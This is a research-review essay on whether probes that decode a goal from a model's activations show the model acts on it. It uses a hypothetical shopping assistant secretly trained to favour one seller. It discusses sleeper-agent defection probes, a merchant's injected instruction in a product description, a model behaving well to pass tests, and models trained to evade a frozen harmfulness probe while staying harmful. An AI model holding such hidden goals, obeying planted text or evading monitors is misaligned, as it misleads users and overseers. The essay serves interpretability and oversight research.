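In the earliest snapshots, after 1,000 training steps, probes could already decode the variable each task depended on, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much this favored the correct answer over its closest competitor, compared with equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, the probe's direction had no more effect than the random ones. In four others, all from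 the first 2,000 steps, pushing toward the correct answer made it less likely. The push worked as intended only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 tests would be expected to cross Xun's threshold by chance.

Steering along the probe's direction had no effect, but the information was plainly reaching Pythia's output. The largest model's answer scores rose from barely better than guessing early in training (an AUROC of 0.52) to 0.91 by the end. The model must have been relying on other directions, layers or token positions, which the experiment did not test because it applied only one push along one direction at one site.

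Xun defends the simple push as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading information from the model is also good for writing it in, and reports that stronger pushes did no better. That defense is fair, but the test addresses a narrower question than whether the model uses what the probe decodes. In the two largest models, the measurement was also too noisy to detect even an effect the size of the largest one found in the study. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model, gave similar but weaker results.

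Some decodable directions can be used to change a model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that distinguishes languages reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but never erased the language completely, so it was probably one useful part of a broader representation. Probe accuracy alone could not have shown that this direction would steer a model and Xun's would not. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats decoding and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

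### Decodable in one place, used in another

Information can also affect the output from parts of a model where a probe can barely decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, keeps a token for each, and gathers information from all of them in an extra summary token.

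Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes, made a copy with one shape missing, and transplanted activations between the two runs. In the middle layers, moving the token of the shape that appears in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though linear probes recovered little about the count from the shapes' tokens in those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting them no longer had any effect. Probes could decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but transplanting it changed the answer only in the final layers.

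Huang and Chang suggest that the network still uses the shapes' tokens in the middle layers but no longer uses them by the end. They call this explanation preliminary, and their evidence comes from one small network and 20 sets of very simple images. With three or four shapes, the middle-layer transplants moved the count in the right direction but often fell short of the true total, so the tokens may have carried only rough information about the count.

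Still, information can end up where it has no route to the answer, including in language models. For example, the shopping assistant's last layer computes activations over the words of a customer's request, but no later layer remains to pass them to the positions where the assistant writes its reply. These activations cannot affect the recommendation, yet a probe might still decode the old goal from them. A probe at a middle layer would be more informative, but the counting network shows that a weak reading there does not guarantee a weak influence.

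### Innocent reasons to represent a bad goal

Even if the network uses a representation of a bad goal, it may use it for something harmless. The researcher's labels mark the requests where the shopping assistant's old goal would have slanted its answer. In most of these, Seller A is an option but a rival has the better offer. A fair assistant has to work that out before it can recommend the rival, so the probe might well succeed even on an assistant that was never biased.

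An assistant may also need to recognize a goal in order to refuse it. If a merchant slips a line into a product description telling the assistant to push Seller A's products, the assistant has to distinguish that line from an ordinary description to disregard it. Training the assistant to resist such attempts could sharpen its representation of favoring Seller A, or even create one. The same applies to a model that checks other models' recommendations for bias.

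Representing a salesman's motives helps a language model predict what he says next. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that moral concepts also help models predict text. The researchers found directions in OLMo-2 7B for several "moral foundations", broad kinds of moral concern. Removing one of these directions made the model worse at continuing text about that foundation, with less effect on text about the others. They didn't test the effect of removing random directions, so some of the effect may be general damage to the model. But if the result holds up, the model uses these directions to write about a moral concern, which it can do without sharing that concern.

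These possibilities make it harder to interpret an ablation. If removing the supposed goal from the shopping assistant changes its recommendations, the assistant was using the representation. But if the assistant then favors Seller A *more*, the representation was probably helping to keep it fair, so the direction of the change matters as much as its size. An ablation that only makes the assistant worse at comparing offers would not be evidence of a hidden goal.

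### Robots that go for the wrong object

The closest analogue to a network that represents a goal without pursuing it comes from robotics. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied four robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies had learned from scenes in which the instruction nearly always named the same object. Jiang and colleagues changed only the instruction, so that it named another object in the scene that the robot could see and reach.

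In simulation, the robots went for the old target in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, depending on the policy, and for the object they had been told to fetch in at most 13 percent. The two policies tested on real robots behaved similarly. One policy, told to pick up the barbecue sauce, kept picking up the tomato sauce. Yet in both policies tested on real robots, a linear probe identified the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy.

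The probe's success is unsurprising, because it read the tokens of the instruction, which name the object. It shows only that the name was still recoverable from those tokens when the robot reached for something else. The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original task fell in every policy, from about 98 percent to 12 percent or less in one set of tasks. The robots needed something like the usual instruction but barely used the part that named the object. Jiang and colleagues found that, by one measure of attention, the instruction's tokens contributed fairly little to the movements, but they do not claim to have found the cause of the failure.

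The robots represented a new goal but pursued an old one, whereas the shopping assistant represents an old goal but behaves as the new training requires. In both cases, a probe can decode a goal with near-perfect accuracy even when the behavior serves a different one.

### When decoding and success rise together

People who put more trust in probes can reply that models often pursue a goal better when it can be decoded better, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. It studies robot policies that have the same fault and that predict how the scene will look next as well as how to move. Its probes read the image patches that showed the objects, rather than the instruction's tokens, and had to tell the named object's patches from those of the alternatives. This is a harder test because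 the same patch counts as the target under one instruction but not under another.

In a policy called OpenWAM, the probes averaged 51.5 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. In a version trained on scenes that paired the same view with different instructions, they averaged 77.5 percent. This kind of training also raised success on new scenes from 11 to 48 percent. Within a single version of the policy, instructions with better probe accuracy tended to have higher success, but the correlations were only about 0.3 and not statistically significant.

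Ji and colleagues then trained the policy to make the named object linearly decodable from the image patches. On one benchmark this raised success from 5.1 to 65.1 percent, even though they discarded the added probes before testing. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that decodability is irrelevant to behavior. But the extra training changed the policy's own weights and taught it which object each instruction referred to, so the gain doesn't show that the original policy was using the information it had.

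To find out, they intervened on the original policy without training it. Take a scene with object A, which the instruction names, and object B, which the robot habitually picks up. Subtract the activation for B from the activation for A, and call the result Δ_A. Then change the instruction to name B, do the same subtraction, and call the result Δ_B. From these they computed

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and U = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2

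so that Δ_A = U + I and Δ_B = U − I. The view is identical in both runs, so I captures what the instruction contributes. U stays the same whatever the instruction, and contains both the visual differences between the objects and the robot's habitual preference for B.

When Ji and colleagues amplified the instruction's contribution, I, by adding 32 times I to A's patches at one layer, the success rate rose from 3.8 to 53.0 percent. Shifting the habitual preference, U, from B toward A raised it to 50.8 percent. The instruction signal had therefore been reaching parts of the policy that could act on it, but a stronger signal had outweighed it. They also estimated the direction in which differences between the objects' activations affect the robot's movement. On scenes left out of the extra training, I contributed 2.8 toward the named object in the original policy and U contributed 9.5 against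 it, a net effect of 6.7 against. After the extra training, I contributed 12.8 toward the named object and U contributed 5.5 against it, a net effect of 7.3 toward it.

Amplifying a signal 32 times takes the activations well outside their normal range, so the usual caution about steering applies. However, the extra training strengthened I in nearly the same direction as before, which suggests that the policy already had a usable signal that was just too weak.

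This supports part of the reply. Decodability and success can rise together because training strengthens a signal that later layers already read. But the usable signal in the original policy was so faint that probes on the image patches barely beat guessing. In other policies, Jiang and colleagues' probes on the instruction's tokens were almost perfect even while the robots reached for the wrong object. A high probe score where the information is bound to be present is weak evidence that the information governs behavior.

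The result also makes it harder to dismiss the shopping assistant's probe. The assistant could give fair answers while its old goal stayed decodable because the later layers ignore the old signal, or because they use it but something stronger usually outweighs it. Removing the old signal and counting changed recommendations might not distinguish these explanations, since nearly every recommendation would stay the same if fairness outweighed the signal by a wide margin. Researchers should therefore also measure the gap between the scores the assistant gives the sellers, which would shift after the removal if the old signal had still been favoring Seller A.

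## The case that goals are attributed from conduct rather than read from activations

Both arguments so far treat the shopping assistant's old goal as something inside the network, and differ over whether it still has any effect. A third view holds that a goal is something we attribute to an agent to explain its conduct. We can tell that a colleague wants a promotion without scanning her brain. We notice which projects she takes on and which she turns down, and we say she wants the promotion because that explains the pattern. On this view, an activation pattern may help cause such conduct and help an observer predict it, but it can't by itself be the goal.

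### Goals as predictions

Philosophers call the best-known version of this view interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman formulate it this way: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). The idea owes much to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett called predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent the "intentional stance", and he held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if this strategy works well on it (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

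The definition doesn't mention the system's internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a belief or an intention therefore requires only the right patterns in the system's behavior as a whole, not any particular internal counterpart.

Dennett's readers disagree about how much the intentional stance implies about a system's nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the stance's usefulness as good evidence that a system really is an agent, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is. A company deciding whether to release the shopping assistant does not need to settle this, because both readings lead to the same predictions about what the assistant will recommend.

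Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into an experiment, though for beliefs and not for goals. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher result. They put 16 questions to the model about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If the model has a belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision of type j, they assumed

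P(yes | z) = σ(α_j + β_j ln(z/(1 − z)))

where σ is the sigmoid function again, and α_j and β_j are constants fitted to that type of decision. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure that extends AUROC to answers other than yes and no. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful way to describe the capable models, at least in settings like these, and they reached that conclusion without looking at any activations.

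One could measure a goal in a similar way. As a toy example, suppose that Seller A and a rival offer the same product, that A is d dollars cheaper, and that the assistant recommends A with probability σ(α + 0.5d). A fair assistant has α = 0 and picks A half the time when the prices are equal. With α = 2, it picks A 88 percent of the time at equal prices, and still picks A half the time when A costs $4 more. An interpretationist could then say that the assistant wants to favor Seller A and that it treats this preference as worth $4.

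### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Another possible explanation for that $4 is that the assistant is trying to find the cheapest offer but overestimates the rival's shipping costs. Either way, α would be 2.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food, safety or a mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two fit the same actions. Smolin and Wilder avoided much of this difficulty by telling the models what to aim for in many of their questions, for example by stating the payoffs of a bet.

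Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments show how activations might help explain a model's conduct. The researchers fitted probes to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid from its activations just before it started to reason about a move, then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Many of the apparent failures to pursue the target may therefore have been competent attempts to reach it with a faulty map.

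That figure would be more informative alongside the rate for randomly chosen mistakes, since a wrong move will often be right on some slightly different map. The decoded maps also accounted for fewer of the model's moves overall, with 82.5 percent optimal on them and about 87 percent optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suspect that they lost information by reducing a blurry map to one position for the model and one for the target. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

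The gap between linear and nonlinear probes, mentioned earlier for one grid size, appeared at all five. According to the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues, the nonlinear probe identified between 69 and 75 percent of squares correctly, and the linear probe between 20 and 39 percent. (The paper gives the linear probe's accuracy as 39.1 percent for 11 by 11 grids, but the poster gives 31.6 for that size and 39.1 for 15 by 15.) On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves were optimal, but the linear probe's accuracy was only 20.3 percent, about the same as random guessing among the five possible labels.

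Information about the target also became harder to decode as the model got closer to acting. After the model finished reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. In experiments they call preliminary, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid in which the target or the model had been moved. Patching a single layer at the positions their probes had read did not affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move.

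The model's behavior around useless keys is harder to interpret. In one test, the grid had two equally short routes to the target, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, and it reached the target slightly less often than on a matching grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). Collecting keys might be a minor goal in its own right, or the model's only goal might be to reach the target and it might wrongly expect keys to help. Both hypotheses predict much the same moves on these grids. Their predictions would differ if picking up a key ended the run and the model understood this, because a model whose only goal was to reach the target would then avoid keys.

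### Four conditions for a belief, carried over to goals

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many theories of belief require no inner representation, but they recommend looking for one anyway. The usual way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. A language model can't collect winnings, but researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it belief-like. They do not apply the conditions to goals, so the right-hand column below is an extension of their proposal.

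| Condition | For a belief | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | The decoded goal matches the model's aim in cases where researchers already know the aim |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are consistent with each other and survive rewording | The decoded preferences do not run in circles, survive rewording and extend to the means of achieving the goal |
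| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | One method of decoding works across situations and across different ways of serving the goal |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | The representation combines with the model's beliefs to select actions |

Accuracy is the hardest requirement to carry over from beliefs to goals. "Paris is in France" is true whatever the model believes, so researchers can check a decoded belief against the world. A goal is neither true nor false, so they can check a decoded goal only against what the model actually pursues. The company knows what the original shopping assistant pursued, so it can test the probe on that model. It can't run the same test on the retrained assistant, because that assistant's goal is what it wanted the probe to find.

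Goals do not have to be as consistent with each other as beliefs do. Believing that a shop is both open and closed is a mistake, but it is normal to want a laptop to be both cheap and fast, even though those aims can conflict. If probes showed that the assistant favored Seller A and also valued fair comparison, the two readings could both be correct.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity mainly because researchers can do little with a representation they have to find again for every subject. They acknowledge some evidence that models fail this condition even for truth, since the direction that separates true from false statements can differ between plain and negated sentences. For goals, failing it may only mean that the goal is narrow, like a bias confined to gift requests.

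Use is the condition that connects the representation to conduct. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that one can't predict what a belief will make a model do without knowing the model's goals, because true beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one mislead them. Likewise, one can't predict what a goal will make a model do without knowing its beliefs. If researchers altered the supposed goal and the assistant stopped favoring Seller A but still reported everyone's prices correctly, the representation would be functioning as a goal. If the assistant started to misreport prices, they would more likely have altered a belief about the offers. The probe's AUROC of 0.97 is some evidence of accuracy but not of use.

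### Reading attitudes from mechanisms

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the most ambitious alternative to relying on conduct. He argues that researchers should aim to read off a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. To do this, they would need to find whole propositions, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They would also need to find the model's attitude toward each proposition, because it might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. In the shopping assistant, "the answer favors Seller A" might be an aim, a prediction or a description of what to avoid.

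In the long term, Chalmers wants to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers contrasts two older projects for interpreting a person from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Chalmers notes that projects like Davidson's have fallen out of favor, and he thinks Lewis's approach suits AI systems because we can know nearly everything about what they compute.

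Even so, Chalmers's account of what makes something a goal involves conduct. He describes two principles that most theories of mental content draw on. One concerns the information a state carries, meaning what tends to cause it, and the other concerns how the system uses the state. On the classic use principle for desire, a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Probes rely mainly on information, and Chalmers doubts that they extend easily from beliefs to goals unless researchers already know the goals from another source.

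He also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which in a neural network would show up in the activations, from standing ones, which would be stored in the weights. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Similarly, a perfect probe on today's shopping requests could miss a standing goal that none of those requests activated.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply that one can't tell similar attitudes apart by examining representations in isolation. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Both states guide action and both have to be fairly consistent, so a representation of either could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's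 conditions. To tell them apart, one has to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the person does, because belief follows the evidence while acceptance varies with the stakes.

Friedman and Duede also discuss a model writing a rhyming couplet. The model appears to settle on a final word in advance, but a second candidate also influences the line. They point out that people with firm plans often act to keep a fallback open, so this internal evidence is compatible with commitment to the first word, even though it might suggest otherwise.

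Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behavior and systematically vary its context: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. They borrow an argument from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Behavior also provides more evidence than it did when Herrmann and Levinstein called it limited, because models can now run code and send email. Probes can still be useful, and Friedman and Duede don't claim otherwise. A researcher could run the shopping assistant's probe in each context and check whether its readings predict changes in what the assistant recommends.

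### The gap between algorithms and intentions

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that even if interpretability researchers understood every step of the assistant's computation, they still might not be able to tell whether it was deceiving anyone. No one has a general method for getting from a description of an algorithm, such as "the assistant multiplies these activations by those weights", to a description of an intention, such as "the assistant is trying to mislead the customer".

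In the simplest case, a single internal variable corresponds to the intention. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, and an observer can read it to tell that the model is about to refuse. But an intention might be built from several simpler states, the network might have several overlapping mechanisms for it, or no part might correspond to it at all. A chess program that searches through possible continuations can "know" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge exists only in the search as a whole. The article cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

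The shopping assistant could have a bias of this sort. Its training may have made it give slightly more weight to fast delivery, long return periods and loyalty points, all of which Seller A offers. Its answers would then lean toward Seller A, even though no representation of favoring Seller A produced them. Its conduct could reveal that the bias is toward the perks, because the assistant would start to lean toward a rival that introduced the same ones.

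The article leaves open whether the gap can be bridged. It suggests breaking strategic deception into abilities that may be easier to find, such as modeling what the user believes and pursuing an aim over a long period, but concedes that this could fail if some of those abilities turn out to have no identifiable parts. The argument is therefore another reason to distrust a failed search for a goal, but it casts less doubt on a successful reading that someone has checked against behavior.

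### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from the inside or the outside. On the behavioral side, they mainly criticize a definition close to interpretationism. Under this definition, a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. But if a maze contains no cheese, every route serves a mouse's goal of getting cheese equally well, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The shopping assistant's tests would have a similar flaw if Seller A had the best offer in all of them.

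One can always make a goal more specific, and the conduct observed so far will fit several versions of it. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Similarly, the assistant's old goal might have been to favor Seller A, Seller A's parent company, or whichever shop the secret trainers had named.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking for goals inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers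 did better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence about probes on language models. It used raw weights instead of activations, and the two tasks differed only in the statistical distribution of their data points, so they were "goals" only in a minimal sense. The assistant's probe also has an easier job, because it only has to detect the goal in the network it was fitted to. The defection probes described earlier did detect installed behavior from activations.

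The worry about how specific a goal is seems more serious, but it doesn't support such a sweeping conclusion. Even if there may be no answer to whether the assistant favors Seller A or its parent company until someone specifies a case where the two goals would lead to different actions, there is an answer to whether it will recommend Seller A at $4 above the best price, and customers have reason to care about it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are.

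### Two assistants with the same record

The hardest case for the view that goals depend on conduct is a pair of models that have behaved identically but differ internally. Two shopping assistants might have answered the same 10,000 requests in the same way. One has a working mechanism that favors Seller A whenever a customer mentions a gift, which no customer has done yet. The other has nothing that favors Seller A. If goals depended only on past conduct, the two assistants would have the same goals. An engineer who could see the mechanism would disagree, and would not release the first assistant.

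Goldstein and Lederman's formulation gives an odd result if "actions" means only past actions. The hypothesis that an assistant wants to compare sellers fairly predicts all 10,000 answers. So does the hypothesis that it wants to favor Seller A on gift requests and to be fair otherwise. Since both hypotheses predict the answers well enough, each assistant would have both goals.

Interpretationists can answer that conduct was always meant to include more than an agent's recorded behavior. *AI Wellbeing* compares their view with dispositionalism, which identifies beliefs and desires with dispositions to act, and finds that both views depend on how the agent is disposed to act. Those dispositions include what it would do in untested conditions. The second assistant would favor Seller A if someone asked for a gift and the first would not, so their goals already differ.

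In this form the view is much more plausible, but it is less independent of activations. The gift mechanism is still not the goal, but before the first gift request it may be the best evidence that the goal exists. Behavior alone could replace that evidence only in favorable conditions. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments on behavior can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can see everything and design the environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these assumptions. They also note that a system with a bad goal might behave well because doing so serves the goal, for instance by helping it pass a test.

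Two assistants could also give the same answer to every possible request and still differ inside. In the earlier toy model, retraining left a signal s that marked when the old goal called for a slanted answer, but the later layers multiplied it by zero. Another assistant could give the same answers without having this signal. An interpretationist will say that neither assistant has the goal of favoring Seller A, which seems right as long as the weights stay fixed. But a small change to one weight would bring back the first assistant's bias, while the second would have to learn it from scratch.

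This is a difference in their dispositions only if further training is a circumstance an assistant can encounter, rather than a change that turns it into a different assistant. Interpretationism doesn't settle that question, just as the example of the packed glass doesn't settle whether a mask can be part of the object. A company that retrains its assistant every month has a practical reason to count further training as a circumstance, because its customers will be using the retrained assistant.

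## What the probe was trained to tell apart, and whose goal it found

The three views first disagree about what the shopping assistant's probe has found. Its AUROC of 0.97 means that something in the activations varies with the researcher's labels. At least four different things could produce this result, which people usually report by saying that the goal is decodable.

| What the probe has picked up | In the shopping assistant | What this supports |
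|---|---|---|
| The text mentions the goal or its subject | The request names Seller A and a cheaper rival | Information about the input has reached this layer |
| Someone in the text holds the goal | A product description urges the assistant to push Seller A | The model represents the goal as somebody's, though not necessarily its own |
| Earlier training on the goal left a trace | The secret training created a pattern that still appears on requests of this kind | Something remains of the old training, which may make the goal easier to adopt again |
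| The model is about to act on the goal | The pattern precedes a slanted answer | The goal is active on inputs like this one |

The score of 0.97 can't show that the retrained assistant is about to act on the goal, because the labels depend only on the request. To test that, the researcher would have to compare activations that precede slanted answers with activations that precede fair ones, and the retrained assistant gives no slanted answers. Anthropic's defection probes could predict misbehavior because the sleeper agents were still misbehaving. For the shopping assistant, the other three explanations remain open, and telling them apart takes several controls.

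### Chance and vocabulary

A linear probe with 4,000 weights can nearly always fit 1,000 labeled requests perfectly, even if the labels are random. It therefore has to succeed on new requests and beat the same kind of probe fitted to shuffled labels. The second test is needed because a researcher who tries 40 layers and reports the best one will usually score a little above 0.5 on new requests even with random labels.

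These checks rule out luck, but the real labels may still correlate only with the wording of the requests. Testing on held-out topics helps somewhat, because a probe fitted to requests about laptops and shoes can't rely on the word "laptop" when it is tested on kettles. Even then, vocabulary can account for much of a probe's accuracy, as Barenholtz (2026) found in *World Properties without World Models*.

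Barenholtz repeated several well-known probing experiments without a language model. He used static word embeddings instead of activations. These give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. One experiment used short stories about characters who feel one of 12 emotions. The instructions for writing the stories forbade the emotion's name and its synonyms. On held-out topics, the averaged word vectors still separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A direction built from the emotion's name alone reached 0.75 to 0.80. Stories about grief share a good deal of vocabulary even when the word "grief" doesn't appear.

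Language models did better than word vectors in an experiment on sentences describing pain. The word vectors separated these sentences from control sentences at 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The word vectors were poor at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), but all 25 language models could do it. Barenholtz therefore treats the word vectors as a baseline that a probe on activations should beat, and does not conclude that language models represent nothing more.

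The researcher could run the same comparison on the shopping assistant by fitting a probe to the averaged word vectors of the requests. If that probe scored 0.95, the assistant's activations could add little. A stronger test would use pairs of requests that contain exactly the same words. In one, Seller A charges $40 and the rival $36, and in the other the prices are swapped. The averaged word vectors are identical, so a probe trained on them would do no better than chance. If the probe on the activations still distinguishes the two requests, it is detecting more than vocabulary. But a fair assistant also has to work out which seller is cheaper, so passing this test is not evidence of the old goal.

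Held-out tests also vary in difficulty. Probes on the activations of two language models predicted the coordinates of places well when Barenholtz held out a random selection of places, but the same kind of probe did worse than guessing the average location when he held out a whole continent at a time. Testing on kettles after fitting on laptops is closer to the random selection, which is the easier test. A harder test would be to fit the probe on requests where the old assistant hid a price difference, then test it on requests where it would have hidden a bad returns policy.

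### Characters and the assistant

Language models read and write about people who want things, and a probe may find a goal that belongs to one of them. The best evidence on how this works concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. (The recipe for Barenholtz's stories came from this study.)

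These "emotion vectors" came entirely from stories about invented characters, but they also influenced Claude's own choices. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The scores ran from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

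The readings also depended on where in the text the researchers took them. They wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, such as an excited announcement that the user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before Claude's reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply correlated more strongly with its emotional tone (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than the lasting state of any one character. The model does keep some record of whose emotion it is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarizes the findings as showing that the model has separate representations for the present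 speaker and the other speaker, and that those for the present speaker overlap with the directions from the stories.

Barenholtz's word vectors can reproduce the decoding of emotions from stories, but not all of the findings. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. Only the dose differs, yet the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers for the dangerous dose. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't explain such cases or the steering results, and thinks these results are the most likely place to find evidence about the model itself.

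Emotions are not goals, and nobody has shown that a commercial bias works the same way. If it does, one direction could be active both when a customer quotes a pushy salesman and when the assistant is about to behave like one. The researcher would then need negative examples in which someone other than the assistant wants to favor Seller A, and would have to specify the token at which to read the probe. A high reading on the salesman's words is weak evidence about the assistant, and one just before the reply is better, though the assistant might be preparing to warn the customer about the salesman.

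The emotion vectors came from characters but could still change the model's own choices. This result is also a reason not to dismiss a reading just because it concerns a character.

### Why a refitted probe nearly always works

Another weakness of the shopping assistant's probe is that the researcher fitted it after the retraining. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) suggests how little such a probe can reveal about behavior. The study started with models that complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harmfulness, and training adjusted the model to lower that score. A penalty kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

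In some runs the researchers froze the probe at the start, and the models soon evaded it. The probe stopped flagging their answers, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless answers to the side the probe classified as harmless, while preserving the gap between them. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore stop flagging harmful answers, but the AUROC would hardly change.

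In other runs they kept updating the probe as the model changed, and harmful compliance did fall, although many of the new answers were garbled and others interpreted the request innocently. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, for example, the retrained Llama explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. On a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers remained coherent.

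They then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. For Llama, a new probe detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.89 before this training. The AUROC was 0.90 after training against a frozen linear probe, which left the model harmful, and also 0.90 after training against an updated one, which made the model much less harmful. For dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards.

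The paper presents this as good news, because developers could train against probes and still monitor the result. That seems right for monitoring, at least in these models. But it also means the new probe's AUROC did not indicate whether the behavior had changed.

The new probes worked because they only had to tell harmful text from harmless text. The researchers fitted them to a public collection of harmful and harmless answers, using the same texts for every model. Each model read these texts but did not write them. Any model that understands the difference between instructions for making a poison and instructions for baking a cake will process the two differently, whatever it would write itself. With thousands of dimensions and plenty of labels, fitting a probe will usually find such a difference. In one example, the retrained Llama turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, and the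 new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Safety training would make a new probe fail only if it left the model unable to recognize harmful text, and the model would then also have trouble refusing harmful requests.

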